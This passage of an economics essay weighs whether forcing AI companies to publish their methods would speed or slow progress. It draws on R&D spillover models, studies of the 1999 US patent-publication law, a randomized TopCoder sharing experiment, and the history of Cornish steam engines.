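The number of firms does not change the basic pattern. With n firms, the total cost reduction for each one is

2K(a − A) / ((n + 1)²bg − 2K), where K = (n − (n − 1)s)(1 + (n − 1)s)

K equals n when firms share nothing or everything, and it is highest when they share half. De Bondt, Slaets and Cassiman (1992) showed in *The degree of spillovers and the number of rivals for maximum effective R&D* that this peak is at half for any number of firms. With three firms and the same numbers as before, costs fall by 23.1 if the firms share nothing or everything and by 33.3 if they share half, so sharing half has a bigger advantage over both extremes than it had with two firms. Three firms that share everything make the same progress as three that share nothing, with one-ninth of the spending.

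A different assumption about what firms share changes the answer much more. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin add the firms' results together, whereas a model by Kamien, Muller and Zang from 1992 adds their spending. Stepanova (2009), in *R&D Spillovers, Concentration and Market Performance*, used their version, in which firm 1's total cost reduction is

X₁ = √[(2/g) · (own spending + s · rivals' spending)]

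With the same numbers for two firms, costs fall by 28.6 with no copying, 20.0 with half copying and 12.5 with full copying. In this version, sharing always slows progress, however much the firms copied before.

The two models differ in how much a second laboratory adds. Suppose two firms each spend 100 on research and share everything. If their results add up, each firm's research saves 10, so with sharing each firm saves 20. If only their spending adds up, they have in effect one project with a budget of 200, which saves each firm 14.1. A single laboratory would have to spend 400 to save 20, so the first model gives the firms a large bonus for working separately. Because of this bonus, Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, considers the first model questionable when firms copy a lot. Applying Amir's test to two firms, Stepanova finds that the model becomes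 questionable when the copied share exceeds about 41%. This is a serious problem for the halfway peak, which lies above that limit.

Which version fits better depends on whether firms develop technologies that complement each other or refine the same one, as Leppälä (2014) suggests in *Theoretical Perspectives on Localised Knowledge Spillovers and Agglomeration*. AI research seems to involve some of both, since the gains measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* added to one another but partly overlapped.

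Leppälä also notes that both models leave out the possibility that firms repeat each other's work. Sharing is therefore more useful than either model implies if it happens early enough to prevent this.

The effect of sharing also depends on how firms compete. In both models, two firms with equal costs still charge more than the product costs to make, so they can earn back some of their research spending. If they sold identical products and competed on price, they would undercut each other until that margin disappeared. Leppälä observes that copying can only reduce research in such a market. AI companies sell similar but not identical models, and few compete at the frontier, so they can probably keep some margin even when their methods are the same.

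### When each invention builds on the last

The firms in these models do research once and then sell their products. In many industries, though, an invention is also the starting point for the next one. The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc, and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, modelled such industries, with rivals that also try different approaches. Copying costs the inventor some current profit, but it lets another firm work on the next improvement, and that firm may have ideas the inventor lacks.

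Suppose one firm has a 60% chance of finding the next improvement, and a line of research ends when nobody finds one. If two firms each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. Counting the original invention, a firm working alone can expect a series of 2.5 inventions, while two firms that copy each other can expect 6.25. If each invention earns 10 for a single seller but 4.5 for each of two competitors, the inventor makes 25 by keeping its rival out and about 28 by letting it copy. Research costs could wipe out this gain, since a longer series takes more attempts. But as long as both firms keep trying, the industry can expect more than twice as many inventions.

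In principle, an inventor could get the same benefit by licensing its work to rivals. But Bessen and Maskin explain that the inventor does not know how much a rival expects to earn from the next improvement, so it may ask for more than the rival will pay. Patents can then block later inventions that would have been worth more than they cost. They also show that firms free to copy come closer to the best level of research for society when inventions build on each other than when there is only one invention.

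American software has been cited as evidence against the idea that stronger patent protection always produces more research. Courts greatly strengthened protection for computer programs in the 1980s and 1990s, but the firms that acquired most of the new patents reduced their research spending relative to sales. The patents may not have caused the fall, since the software market was changing in other ways and the ratio can drop simply because sales grow.

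The argument for copying also depends on the inventor earning something before rivals can compete. Bessen and Maskin assume that rivals first need specialised skills or equipment, and they note that a delay before copying would work as well. They accept that if anyone could enter the market and copy every invention immediately, the inventor's revenue would fall to zero and some protection would be essential.

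A law requiring immediate publication would move AI closer to that case. Training a leading model takes expensive data centres and experienced engineers, which keeps most newcomers out, but the inventor's main competitors already have both. Bessen and Maskin also compare patents with no patents, and firms without patents can still keep their methods secret, so rivals have to work them out. Their model therefore gives more support to letting firms copy what they can discover than to making inventors disclose everything at once.

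### Doing research in order to copy

A firm in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model can copy its rival's results without doing any research itself. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that this is unrealistic, because firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Engineers who have never trained a large model may not understand why a published method works, or know what to change when it fails on their own machines.

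If doing research lets a firm copy more of other firms' discoveries, then publication has two opposite effects on how much research it does. The firm keeps less of the benefit from its own discoveries, but it has more to learn from other people's, so a team that can use them becomes more valuable. Cohen and Levinthal showed that the learning effect can be large enough for copying between competitors to increase an industry's total research.

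Outside knowledge should give firms the most reason to invest in their own research when it is hard to use. A short paper about a training method leaves rivals with a lot of work that requires good researchers. They have less to do if they also get working code, complete training logs and a list of failed experiments. A rule requiring very thorough publication could therefore spread methods faster but give firms less reason to keep their own research teams.

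Survey evidence suggests that the learning effect may be weak between direct competitors. Lhuillery (2011), in *Absorptive capacity, efficiency effect and competitors' spillovers*, noted that surveys usually collect data on learning from others only if a firm has innovated, so they miss firms that learned enough from their rivals to do without innovation. In Swiss surveys, which cover both innovating and non-innovating firms, knowledge from rivals discouraged manufacturers from doing research at all.

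The economist Marco Ceccagnoli also found that copying by other innovators discouraged research, using the 1994 survey of American laboratories that Cohen and colleagues had worked with. The effect was weaker where more of a firm's rivals did not innovate. The main competitors in frontier AI all innovate, so this gives little reason to expect a weaker effect there. Some of the Swiss manufacturers gave up research altogether, but a large AI company is unlikely to do that. If publication discouraged its research, it would more likely spend less on finding new methods.

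### Catching up once and sharing permanently

Publication also changes how close competitors are to each other. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued in *Competition and Innovation* that a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit after innovating and its profit now. More competition can reduce both, so it encourages innovation when it reduces current profit more than profit after innovating.

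Suppose two equally advanced firms each earn 20, and either would earn 50 if an invention put it ahead. Each has 30 to gain from the invention. Fiercer competition might reduce the equally advanced firms' profits to 5 each but a leader's only to 45, because a firm with a better product can still charge more for it. The gain from getting ahead rises to 40, so both firms have more reason to innovate.

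Fierce competition can discourage a firm that has fallen behind from innovating, because it reduces the gain from catching up. If the firm earns 5 under mild competition and could earn 20 by drawing level, it gains 15. Under fierce competition, it might earn 1 and get only 5 after catching up, a gain of 4. Firms that are already level, however, have more reason to innovate when competition increases. Aghion and colleagues therefore expected innovation across an economy to rise with competition at first, then fall as more industries came to consist of a leader and discouraged followers.

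Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, with lower margins indicating more competition. Innovation was highest where margins were about 5% of sales, after allowing for the cost of capital, and lower where margins were much larger or smaller. The pattern remained when they used changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and decisions by the British competition authority. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because innovation affected competition. But patent counts do not include secret methods, and when they measured innovation by research spending instead, in a much smaller sample, the pattern was not statistically significant.

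In theory, a one-time release of methods may affect research differently from a permanent disclosure rule. If a government ordered all firms to publish their current methods once, the followers would move closer to the leader. In the example with fierce competition, a leader earning 45 and a follower earning 1 would become level, each earning 5. Either firm could then gain 40 by finding something new and keeping it to itself, so research might intensify.

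If both firms had to share every new method immediately, neither could get ahead and earn the leader's 45. An inventor would still gain if better products or lower costs increased both firms' profits, which is why research does not fall to zero in the duopoly model. A supposedly one-time release could also remove the reward for getting ahead if firms expected the government to order another one.

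A delay before publication falls between these cases. A long delay may leave the reward almost unchanged, while a very short one has much the same effect as immediate sharing.

A one-time release can also increase total research without speeding up the most advanced firm. In the duopoly model with no copying, suppose the leader starts with a unit cost of 100 and its rival with 120. The leader does 45.7 units of research and the rival does 5.7. If a release lowers the rival's cost to 100 before research begins, each firm does 28.6. Total research rises from 51.4 to 57.1, but the lowest unit cost in the industry ends up at 71.4 instead of 54.3. The leader does less research because it expects to sell fewer units, so each reduction in unit cost saves it less.

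In Aghion and colleagues' theory, a leader might instead work harder to pull ahead of a rival that has caught up. Which effect is stronger depends on how much more a leader earns than a firm that is level with its rival. In AI, the leading closed developers were already nearly level in spring 2026, so a one-time release might change little between them. Developers several months behind would have more to learn, although some would still lack the chips to compete at the frontier.

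The table lists the conditions under which sharing is more likely to speed up or slow down progress. These models treat research as one activity and leave out catastrophes that could harm every firm, so they do not show whether faster progress would be safer.

| What matters | Sharing is more likely to speed progress if | Sharing is more likely to slow progress if |
|---|---|---|
| Copying before the rule | Rivals can copy very little | Rivals can already copy about half or more |
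| How results combine | Firms discover different things that add up | Firms refine the same thing |
| Later inventions | Each builds on the last, and rivals try different approaches | The research leads to only one invention |
| Using rivals' methods | Firms need research teams of their own | Anyone can use the methods immediately |
| Profit after copying | Firms can still charge more than their costs | Price competition removes the margin |
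| Research budgets | Firms that share also set budgets together | Each firm sets its own budget |
| Timing | One release brings followers level, and later methods can stay private | Firms must share every new method at once |

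## What happened when patents were published sooner?

In 1999 the US Congress passed the American Inventors Protection Act, which made most inventors publish their patent applications about two years sooner and left their other rights almost unchanged. This makes it the cleanest test so far of whether forcing earlier publication speeds research up or slows it down.

Before the Act, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. It never published applications that it rejected or that inventors withdrew. For applications filed on or after 29 November 2000, the Act required publication 18 months after filing, even if the office had not reached a decision. Congress wanted American researchers to find out sooner what foreign competitors were doing and stop repeating it. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to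 the Senate to oppose the change because they expected it to hurt small inventors and lead to fewer inventions.

Congress softened the rule in two ways. Inventors who did not seek a patent abroad could keep their application secret until grant, though only 8.6% of successful applicants did so. Patent owners could also claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention between publication and grant, provided that the granted claims were substantially the same as the published ones.

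Johnson and Popp (2003), in *Forced Out of the Closet*, used patents from 1976 to 1996 to forecast the Act's effects. They expected knowledge to spread faster, and they expected the Act to affect major inventions the most because those take longer to get through the patent office.

### What later inventors did with the information

A simple comparison of patents before and after November 2000 would be misleading, because the dot-com boom was collapsing at the same time. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, got around this by using inventions with patent applications on both sides of the Atlantic. The European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months since it opened in 1977, so the Act changed nothing there. They matched 316,563 American patents to their European "twins", which cover the same inventions, and calculated

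effect of the Act = change in the American patents − change in their European twins

Anything that affects both twins, such as the quality of the invention or a slump in its industry, cancels out.

They measured the spread of knowledge by counting citations from later patents. After the Act, American patents received 14.7% more citations in the ten years after publication, relative to their twins. They received 5.7% more in the first five years but fewer in the first three, probably because the count for older patents started at grant, when a patent gets a burst of attention. The time from application to the first few citations fell by 25–29%. Part of that fall is automatic, since nobody can cite an application before it is public.

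Citations are an imperfect sign of learning, because a patent can cite an earlier one that its inventor never used. But several checks suggest that information did spread between firms. Firms did not consistently cite their own earlier patents more often, which is what one would expect if the Act mattered only to outsiders. American patents granted within 18 months, which the Act could not have affected, gained no citations. The effects were also larger when Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which are harder for Americans to read than European ones. This last result also shows a limit of the twin method. Because the inventions were already public in Europe, the method measures the benefit of making information easier to find and probably understates the benefit of revealing something for the first time.

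If earlier publication prevents duplication, near-identical patents should become rarer. Hegde and colleagues described each patent by the share of its classification codes that fell into each of 7,154 technical groups. They then compared it with patents that other inventors filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later:

similarity = (N₁ · N₂) / (|N₁| × |N₂|)

N₁ and N₂ are the two patents' lists of shares. The result is 1 if both patents have the same mix of groups and 0 if they have none in common. After the Act, similarity rose by about 12% for pairs in the middle of the range and fell by about 2% for pairs already among the closest 5%. Inventors seem to have borrowed more from neighbouring work and moved away from work already done. The fall among the closest pairs is less certain because it did not appear in a comparison of the patents' text instead of their codes.

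They also found that inventors abandoned up to 5.2% fewer applications than the earlier trend predicted, presumably because they could see sooner that someone else had invented the same thing first. This result depends heavily on the trend, since the share of applications that ended in a patent fell from 75.4% before the Act to 69.5% after it. The researchers could not use twins here because their matched sample contained only American applications that had succeeded.

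Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Early disclosure law reduces duplication in the US and European patent systems*, measured duplication more directly. When a patent examiner rejects a claim as old or obvious, the examiner names the earlier patent that blocks it. If two inventors filed applications of similar quality on 28 and 30 November 2000, a rival could read the later one in mid-2002, but the earlier one might stay secret until 2004. In the meantime the rival could unknowingly reinvent it, so the 28 November patent should block more claims.

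Patents filed only in the United States in the month after the Act took effect blocked about 10–13% fewer later American claims than those filed the month before. Across three methods and both patent systems, the reductions ranged from 2.9% to 14.3%. When Lück and colleagues compared patents whose inventors had opted out of early publication with similar older patents, they found no effect. The reductions were largest in computers and communications, the broad field closest to AI, and smaller in chemistry and medicine.

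Rejected claims are only an indirect measure of duplicated research. A firm might finish its work, discover a rival's application and leave the overlapping claim out of its own. That would save lawyers and examiners a lot of time, but the firm would already have paid for the duplicated research.

Later inventions also seem to have been more incremental. Hegde and colleagues found that patenting rose by about 6%, but owners became less likely to pay to keep their patents in force, and new patents drew on a narrower range of earlier fields. The rise in patenting therefore overstates how much faster technology advanced.

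### Did firms spend more on research or less?

Evidence that knowledge was spreading does not show whether firms still wanted to produce it. Hegde and colleagues examined that question by comparing listed American firms from 1998 to 2003. Before the Act, a patent on transmitting digital information took about 48 months to be granted, while one on artificial flowers, wigs and masks took about 19. A firm in a slow field therefore lost much more secrecy, and so did the other firms in that field.

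Firms in fields where publication moved up by about 16 months more (one standard deviation) increased research spending by 4% relative to less exposed firms. Raising the research tax credit from 20% to 26% would have produced an estimated increase of the same size. Spending rose most in fields where technology changes quickly and where many inventors opted out of early publication, which suggests they valued secrecy. The estimates for spending relative to firm size were less stable and depended on which small firms the sample included.

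Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, reached the opposite conclusion. She used data from 1996 to 2005 on about 850 firms that patented regularly. About 650 of them had usually kept their inventions unpublished anywhere in the world for more than 18 months, and the Act cut their average delay from 26 months to 17 within a year. Those firms reduced research spending, as a share of their assets, by 10–13% relative to the others. The firms that lost the most secrecy made the largest cuts.

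| | Hegde and colleagues | Valentine |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Listed firms with sales above $50 million, including some without patents | Firms that patented regularly and stayed in the data for ten years |
| Measure of exposure | Past delays typical of the firm's fields | Past delays of the firm's own patents |
| Measure of research | Total spending | Spending as a share of assets |
| Change in research | Up 4% for about 16 months of earlier publication | Down 10–13% compared with less affected firms |

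Firm size explains some of this. In Valentine's data, the largest quarter of firms did not change their research spending, and their market share rose. The smaller firms made all the cuts. They also produced fewer patents per dollar of research, and later patents cited theirs less, so the cuts were not just gains in efficiency. Large firms can use a rival's discovery in more products and can better afford to sue anyone who copies theirs. Large firms also owned 78% of the patents in the sample, so studies that count patents or citations mostly measure the effect on large firms.

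Other details make the 10–13% figure less convincing. The cut disappears when she divides research spending by sales instead of assets. She argues that sales were too volatile in those years to be a good measure, which is reasonable, but a large cut should show up in more than one measure. However, she found no sign that the dot-com crash was responsible when she repeated her tests without high-technology firms and when she tried a false date during an earlier recession. Smaller firms also asked the patent office to publish more of their applications even earlier than the Act required, which they probably would not have done if disclosure only hurt them. She argues that they wanted to find licensees sooner and that the remaining months of secrecy were now less valuable.

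In a later paper, Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, separated what a firm learns from what it gives away. Innovation rose at firms whose rivals had to reveal more, and fell at firms whose own work became more visible to rivals. As Hegde and colleagues describe it, the measure behind this was

relative spillover = ln(rivals' average publication delay / own average publication delay)

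If a firm's patents used to stay secret for 24 months and its rivals' for 42, the Act makes the firm's work public 6 months earlier and its rivals' work public 24 months earlier. The firm's relative spillover is ln(42/24), or about 0.56, and it should gain. A firm in the opposite position scores −0.56 and reveals much more than it learns. Hegde and colleagues object that a firm's own delays partly reflect its size and how much it spends on lawyers, so they used field-wide averages instead.

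This distinction partly reconciles the studies. In a slow field, every firm's patents appear sooner, so the field's average includes both what firms learn from others and what they lose by disclosing. Measuring a firm by its own past delays puts more weight on what it loses. Both results could be right if publication harmed the most exposed firms but helped their competitors more. However, they cannot both describe the average effect on the same kind of firm, and the total effect is still disputed. Valentine reads an early version of Kim's work as showing a net fall in innovation. She also mentions two working papers, one by Guo and one by Hussinger, Keusch and Moers, in which research spending did not change but firms relied more on trade secrets.

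The evidence that earlier publication spread knowledge and reduced overlap is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised or lowered research spending. Lück and colleagues looked for a fall in national research spending and did not find one they could attribute to the Act. A collapse in the incentive to invent, such as the Nobel laureates feared, would probably have been visible.

Some firms with the most to lose responded by obscuring details in their patents that would reveal their business plans, according to a text analysis in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation* (Kim, 2019). The effect of a disclosure rule also depends on how strictly officials enforce it. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less by chance, and Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) used this to study enforcement in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation*.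 Patents from lenient examiners contained poorer descriptions and led to significantly less follow-on innovation. A regulator of AI research would also face uninformative disclosures, and the problem would probably be worse, since a training recipe can look complete and still lack the detail that makes it work.

### Libraries and secrecy orders

The 1999 Act changed both what inventors could learn and how long they could keep their own inventions secret, while the spread of patent libraries changed only what they could learn. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to search complete American patents had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of a few designated libraries, which numbered 20 in 1975. Over the next two decades, the office added more until every state had at least one. A new library made patents easier for local inventors to read without weakening anyone's legal rights.

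*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the areas around these libraries with areas around similar government-document libraries that did not hold patents. Patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 8–20%, with a preferred estimate of 18%, or about three extra patents a year per 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, about as far as people would commute. It was strongest in chemistry, where readers can learn a lot from a written formula. The extra patents mostly used technical words that were new to the area but already familiar elsewhere in the country.

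Librarians had to apply to join the scheme, and some may have applied because they expected local invention to grow. But patenting had followed similar paths in both kinds of area beforehand. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018), an earlier version of the same study, also found that the advantage disappeared once the internet arrived, as expected if access to patents was the cause. The library evidence shows that reading about inventions helps people invent, but, as Furman and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show what happens to research spending when every firm in the country has to reveal more.

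Patent secrecy during the Second World War slowed other people's work, the opposite of what faster publication later did. The patent office ordered the inventors of more than 11,000 applications to keep them secret, including ones for radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also held back follow-on inventions and commercial use. An earlier version, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), also reported that fewer newcomers took up patenting.

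The orders also withheld the patent itself, so an affected firm lost its legal protection as well as its freedom to publish. That probably helps explain why, as Gross also found, affected firms moved their patenting into other fields until at least 1960, fifteen years after the war.

### Where inventors go when they cannot rely on patents

A disclosure rule could change what firms research without changing how much research they do, if new rules for one kind of invention make firms work on another. The best-known evidence of such a shift is in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005), in which the economic historian Petra Moser used catalogues of almost 15,000 exhibits from the world's fairs in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The exhibits included unpatented inventions, so she could compare countries with patent laws to countries without any, such as Switzerland and Denmark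 in 1851.

Inventors in countries without patents concentrated on a few industries where they could protect their work in other ways, mainly through secrecy. About a quarter of those countries' exhibits at the 1851 world's fair were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh elsewhere. Inventors in countries with patents worked in a wider range of industries and produced more manufacturing machinery, which a competitor could take apart and copy. The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, and by the 1876 fair the share of its exhibits in food processing, where recipes were easy to hide, had risen from 11% to 37%.

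Small countries differed in many other ways, and the Swiss already had a watchmaking industry. The Dutch shift is more persuasive because it followed a change in the law within one country, but it is a single case, and other events of the 1870s could explain it. The evidence from the fairs suggests that inventors move towards whatever they can still protect, which is not necessarily the most useful or the safest thing.

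For AI companies, the equivalent of food processing would be work that a publication rule does not cover, such as data preparation if the rule covered only algorithms. Moser's inventors could also keep their work secret, an option that a rule requiring total research transparency would try to remove.

### Publishing without exclusive rights

Patent holders can stop others from using what they publish, but an AI company required to publish its methods might not have that right. Hegde and colleagues point out that without the Act's provision for royalties, early disclosure would have put inventors at greater risk of being displaced by rivals, and some would have delayed disclosure. The increase in research spending they found occurred in a system where inventors keep a legal monopoly for years after publication.

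The 1956 settlement of an antitrust case against the Bell telephone company comes closer to the position of an AI company without patents. Bell agreed to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents for free, but could still charge reasonable fees for later ones. The patents were already public, so the main change was that other firms could now use them without paying. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents owned by other firms. Follow-on invention by other firms increased by about 17% in the first five years, and young and small companies produced most of the increase.

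All of it came from outside telecommunications. Bell still ran most of the American telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival with a better telephone switch had almost nobody to sell it to. In other industries, such as electronics, where firms used the transistor, newcomers could find their own customers for products that used Bell's technology. Releasing AI methods might work similarly, with most of the new inventions coming from firms that build specialised or smaller systems.

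Bell's settlement was a one-time release of past work by a protected monopoly that could still earn money from telephones, so it is weak evidence of whether competing firms would keep inventing if they had to give away every new result. Two studies of corporate research suggest that many would do less research. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer examined 800,000 scientific publications by companies between 1980 and 2015. Firms did more research when they used the results in their own inventions, and less when rivals used them. Firms that were hurt more by rivals' use were more likely to shift their budgets from research towards development.

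Firms can also do less follow-on research when they lose patent protection. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) studied this in *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?* According to ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that favours strong intellectual property rights, firms whose protection weakened did 37% less follow-on research. This figure doesn't measure the effect on the whole industry, because other firms may have done more with the same ideas, as they did with Bell's. But it is a reason not to apply the 4% increase from the 1999 Act to companies that would publish without protection.

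AI companies could try to patent their methods before publishing them, but such patents are hard to enforce when a method leaves no trace in the finished model. Most of the evidence from the patent studies covers only inventions that firms had already decided to reveal eventually, so it leaves out those most like the training recipes that many AI companies keep secret.

The timing also differs. The 1999 Act moved publication from about 42 months after filing to 18 months, so inventors still had a year and a half to start on their next invention. Most AI companies' secrets last less than 18 months, so a delay that long would do them very little harm. Total research transparency would cut the delay to almost nothing, which is a much larger change, relative to the speed of the field, than the Act required of patent holders.

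## What happens when rivals share unfinished work?

Most inventors apply for a patent once they have something that works, so the 1999 Act mainly sped up the publication of finished ideas. Total research transparency would also reveal work in progress. That would prevent more duplication, but rivals could also finish someone else's idea first. Credit would be harder to assign than it is for a patent or a journal article, which is complete and has names on it, because it is hard to tell how much a half-written program contributed to a rival's later success.

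Researchers have studied this kind of early sharing among programmers in an online contest, engineers at Cornish mines and American chip makers.

### A programming contest with and without secrets

For their study *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems for prizes. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write an algorithm that identified the gene segments that had formed each of 100,000 genetic sequences. Programmers could submit code as often as they liked, and an automatic test scored it for accuracy and speed. There was no single correct answer, so programmers could always improve a good algorithm a little.

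The 733 people who signed up did not yet know what the problem was. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill, then went down the list three at a time, randomly assigning one person to each of three groups. This made the groups similar in ability, with 244 or 245 members each. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In another, members could see every submission in their group immediately, along with its score and its author's name. (The laboratories of the Human Genome Project worked similarly, releasing their data within 24 hours.) The third group kept its code secret for the first week and shared everything in the second.

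The secret and sharing groups each had $1,000 a week in prizes. In the secret group, the top five programmers won all of it, with $500 for first place. In the sharing group, the top five won half, with $250 for first place. The other half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Secret until the end | Secret for a week, then shared | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
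| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing discouraged people from taking part. Only 14% of the sharing group submitted anything, compared with 19% of the secret group. Those who did averaged three submissions each, compared with about seven in the secret group. (The paper reports 3.9 for the sharing group, but its totals imply 3.0.) Participants in the sharing group also reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the secret group, although only 60% of participants answered that question. If the others worked similar hours, the sharing group produced its much better algorithm with about half the total work, roughly 330 hours compared with 650.

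The group that shared its submissions built on its best early code. Of the 33 people who submitted something, 30 looked at other people's submissions, averaging 34 each, mostly in the first week. Lakhani said in a talk that the overall winner came from this group and that the next five entries were derived from the winner's, according to notes in Joho the Blog's *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation*. An earlier version of the study, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013), reports that sharing raised average performance. But the median score was slightly lower than in the secret group, so the gain went to the top scorers.

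To measure variety, three experts with PhDs broke the programs down into ten basic techniques and counted each combination as a separate approach. The sharing group tried 30% fewer approaches. Some of that drop simply reflects the smaller number of submissions, and per submission the group actually tried more approaches than the secret group did. How each group spread its submissions is better evidence that people were converging. Boudreau and Lakhani measured this by adding up squared shares:

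concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Here s₁ is the share of the group's submissions that used the first approach, s₂ the share that used the second, and so on. The result was 0.099 for the secret group and 0.149 for the sharing group. Submissions spread evenly over ten approaches would give about the first figure, and submissions spread evenly over seven would give about the second.

Every submission from the sharing group used an approach that ranked in the top half, based on the highest score anyone in the experiment reached with it. This suggests that sharing steered people away from bad ideas. But the measure is partly circular, because an approach that many people improve together will end up with a high score, while one that a single person tries for an afternoon may look worse than it is.

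A larger weakness is that the experiment included only one group of each kind. People in the sharing group copied from one another, so a single brilliant early submission could have raised all the top scores, and a second contest might have gone differently. Somewhat reassuringly, the group that shared in the second week fell between the other two on entry, submissions, approaches and best score. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that sharing will usually produce the better result, but they are more confident in the trade-off between effort and reuse.

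The prizes also complicate the comparison. First place was worth half as much in the sharing group, which may have put some people off even if they did not mind showing their code. But people in that group were also paid when others reused their work, and without those payments, effort could have fallen further. A law requiring AI companies to publish their methods might not provide such payments.

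Some people will also try to get around a sharing rule. According to Joho the Blog, one programmer in the sharing group admitted to holding work back until nobody else could benefit from it. He won the top prize in the second week, and other participants shamed him in the forums. An AI company with far more money at stake would probably put up with some shaming, so a sharing rule would need a way to detect delays.

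Delaying sharing by one week kept most of the entry and variety seen in the secret group, and the best score was still higher than without sharing. But one week was half of the contest, so the delay is proportionally more like waiting several months to publish in AI than publishing within days.

### Steam engines in Cornwall

The contest lasted two weeks, while Cornish mines shared engine designs for most of the nineteenth century. The mines produced copper and tin and needed steam engines to pump out floodwater. Coal had to come by sea from Wales and was expensive, so mine owners paid close attention to an engine's fuel efficiency, which they called its duty:

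duty = (pounds of water × feet raised) / bushels of coal burned

*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how Cornish mine owners came to share engine designs. James Watt's firm used his patent on a more efficient engine to charge them a third of what they saved on fuel and to stop Cornish engineers from developing improved engines of their own. After the patent expired in 1800, the owners enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which disclosed both methods and outcomes by listing each engine's design, operating procedures and duty (the work it did per unit of coal).

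Cornish engines had an average duty of about 17 million in 1798, according to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history. The 21 engines in the reports for 1812 averaged 19.3 million. William Pole, an engineer whom Nuvolari quotes, put the average at 28 million in 1821 and above 50 million in 1844, when the best engines exceeded 100 million. Efficiency therefore grew by about 1% a year before the reports, 4% a year in their first decade and 2.5% a year after that. By 1844, a mine needed about a third as much coal as in 1798 to pump the same amount of water.

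The reports were probably not the only cause of the gains. Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type at about the time the reports began, and he let anyone copy it. Copper mining was also expanding, so owners were ordering many new engines, which gave engineers more chances to experiment. The early averages also depend on which mines had joined. Still, Pole attributed the gains after 1821 to many small changes, such as larger boilers and better insulation, and found it hard to say who had made them. Engineers find such changes more easily when they can compare dozens of working engines, especially when, as in this case, no theory reliably predicts which design will work best. One critic argued in 1838 that the Cornish figures had to be wrong because the accepted theory of heat allowed a duty of at most 44 million.

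The mine owners paid for the reports and the engines and received much of the benefit. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the district. Engineers worked for a mine on one engine at a time and competed for reputation and the next commission. A high place in the monthly list helped them get both. John Taylor, a leading mine owner, wrote in 1830 that since Watt's day "no one who has improved our engines has reaped pecuniary reward", and that engineers should therefore at least have the credit.

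Owners also avoided engines that required them to pay a patent holder. Arthur Woolf patented an engine in 1804, and most owners waited until the patent expired in 1818 to install it. Woolf did not patent the valve he invented in 1823. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari calculates that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers made their greatest progress.

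The economist Robert Allen called this kind of sharing "collective invention" in 1983, after studying ironmakers in Cleveland, in the north of England. Between 1850 and 1875, they told each other how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces worked. Nuvolari recounts in *Collective Inventions* that furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet tall and the air blown into them went from 600°F to 1,400°F. Both changes saved fuel. The firms spent little on research as such, because they learned from furnaces they needed to build anyway. Cornish mines learned in much the same way, so neither industry had much research spending for sharing to discourage.

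Cornish mine owners used engines but did not sell them, so a better engine at the next mine did not take away their customers. AI companies, however, sell the models that their methods produce. An investor with stakes in several AI companies might gain from sharing between them, as mine investors did, but each company would still have a reason to keep its best methods to itself.

Publication did not work nearly as well outside Cornwall. Manufacturers in the north of England could read about the high-pressure engines, but most kept their low-pressure ones until at least the late 1840s. Their coal was cheaper, and many distrusted high pressure or the Cornish figures. In 1855, some of them founded an association in Manchester to report on boiler safety and efficiency, using Lean's reports as a model, but few engine users joined.

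### What chip makers did with the savings

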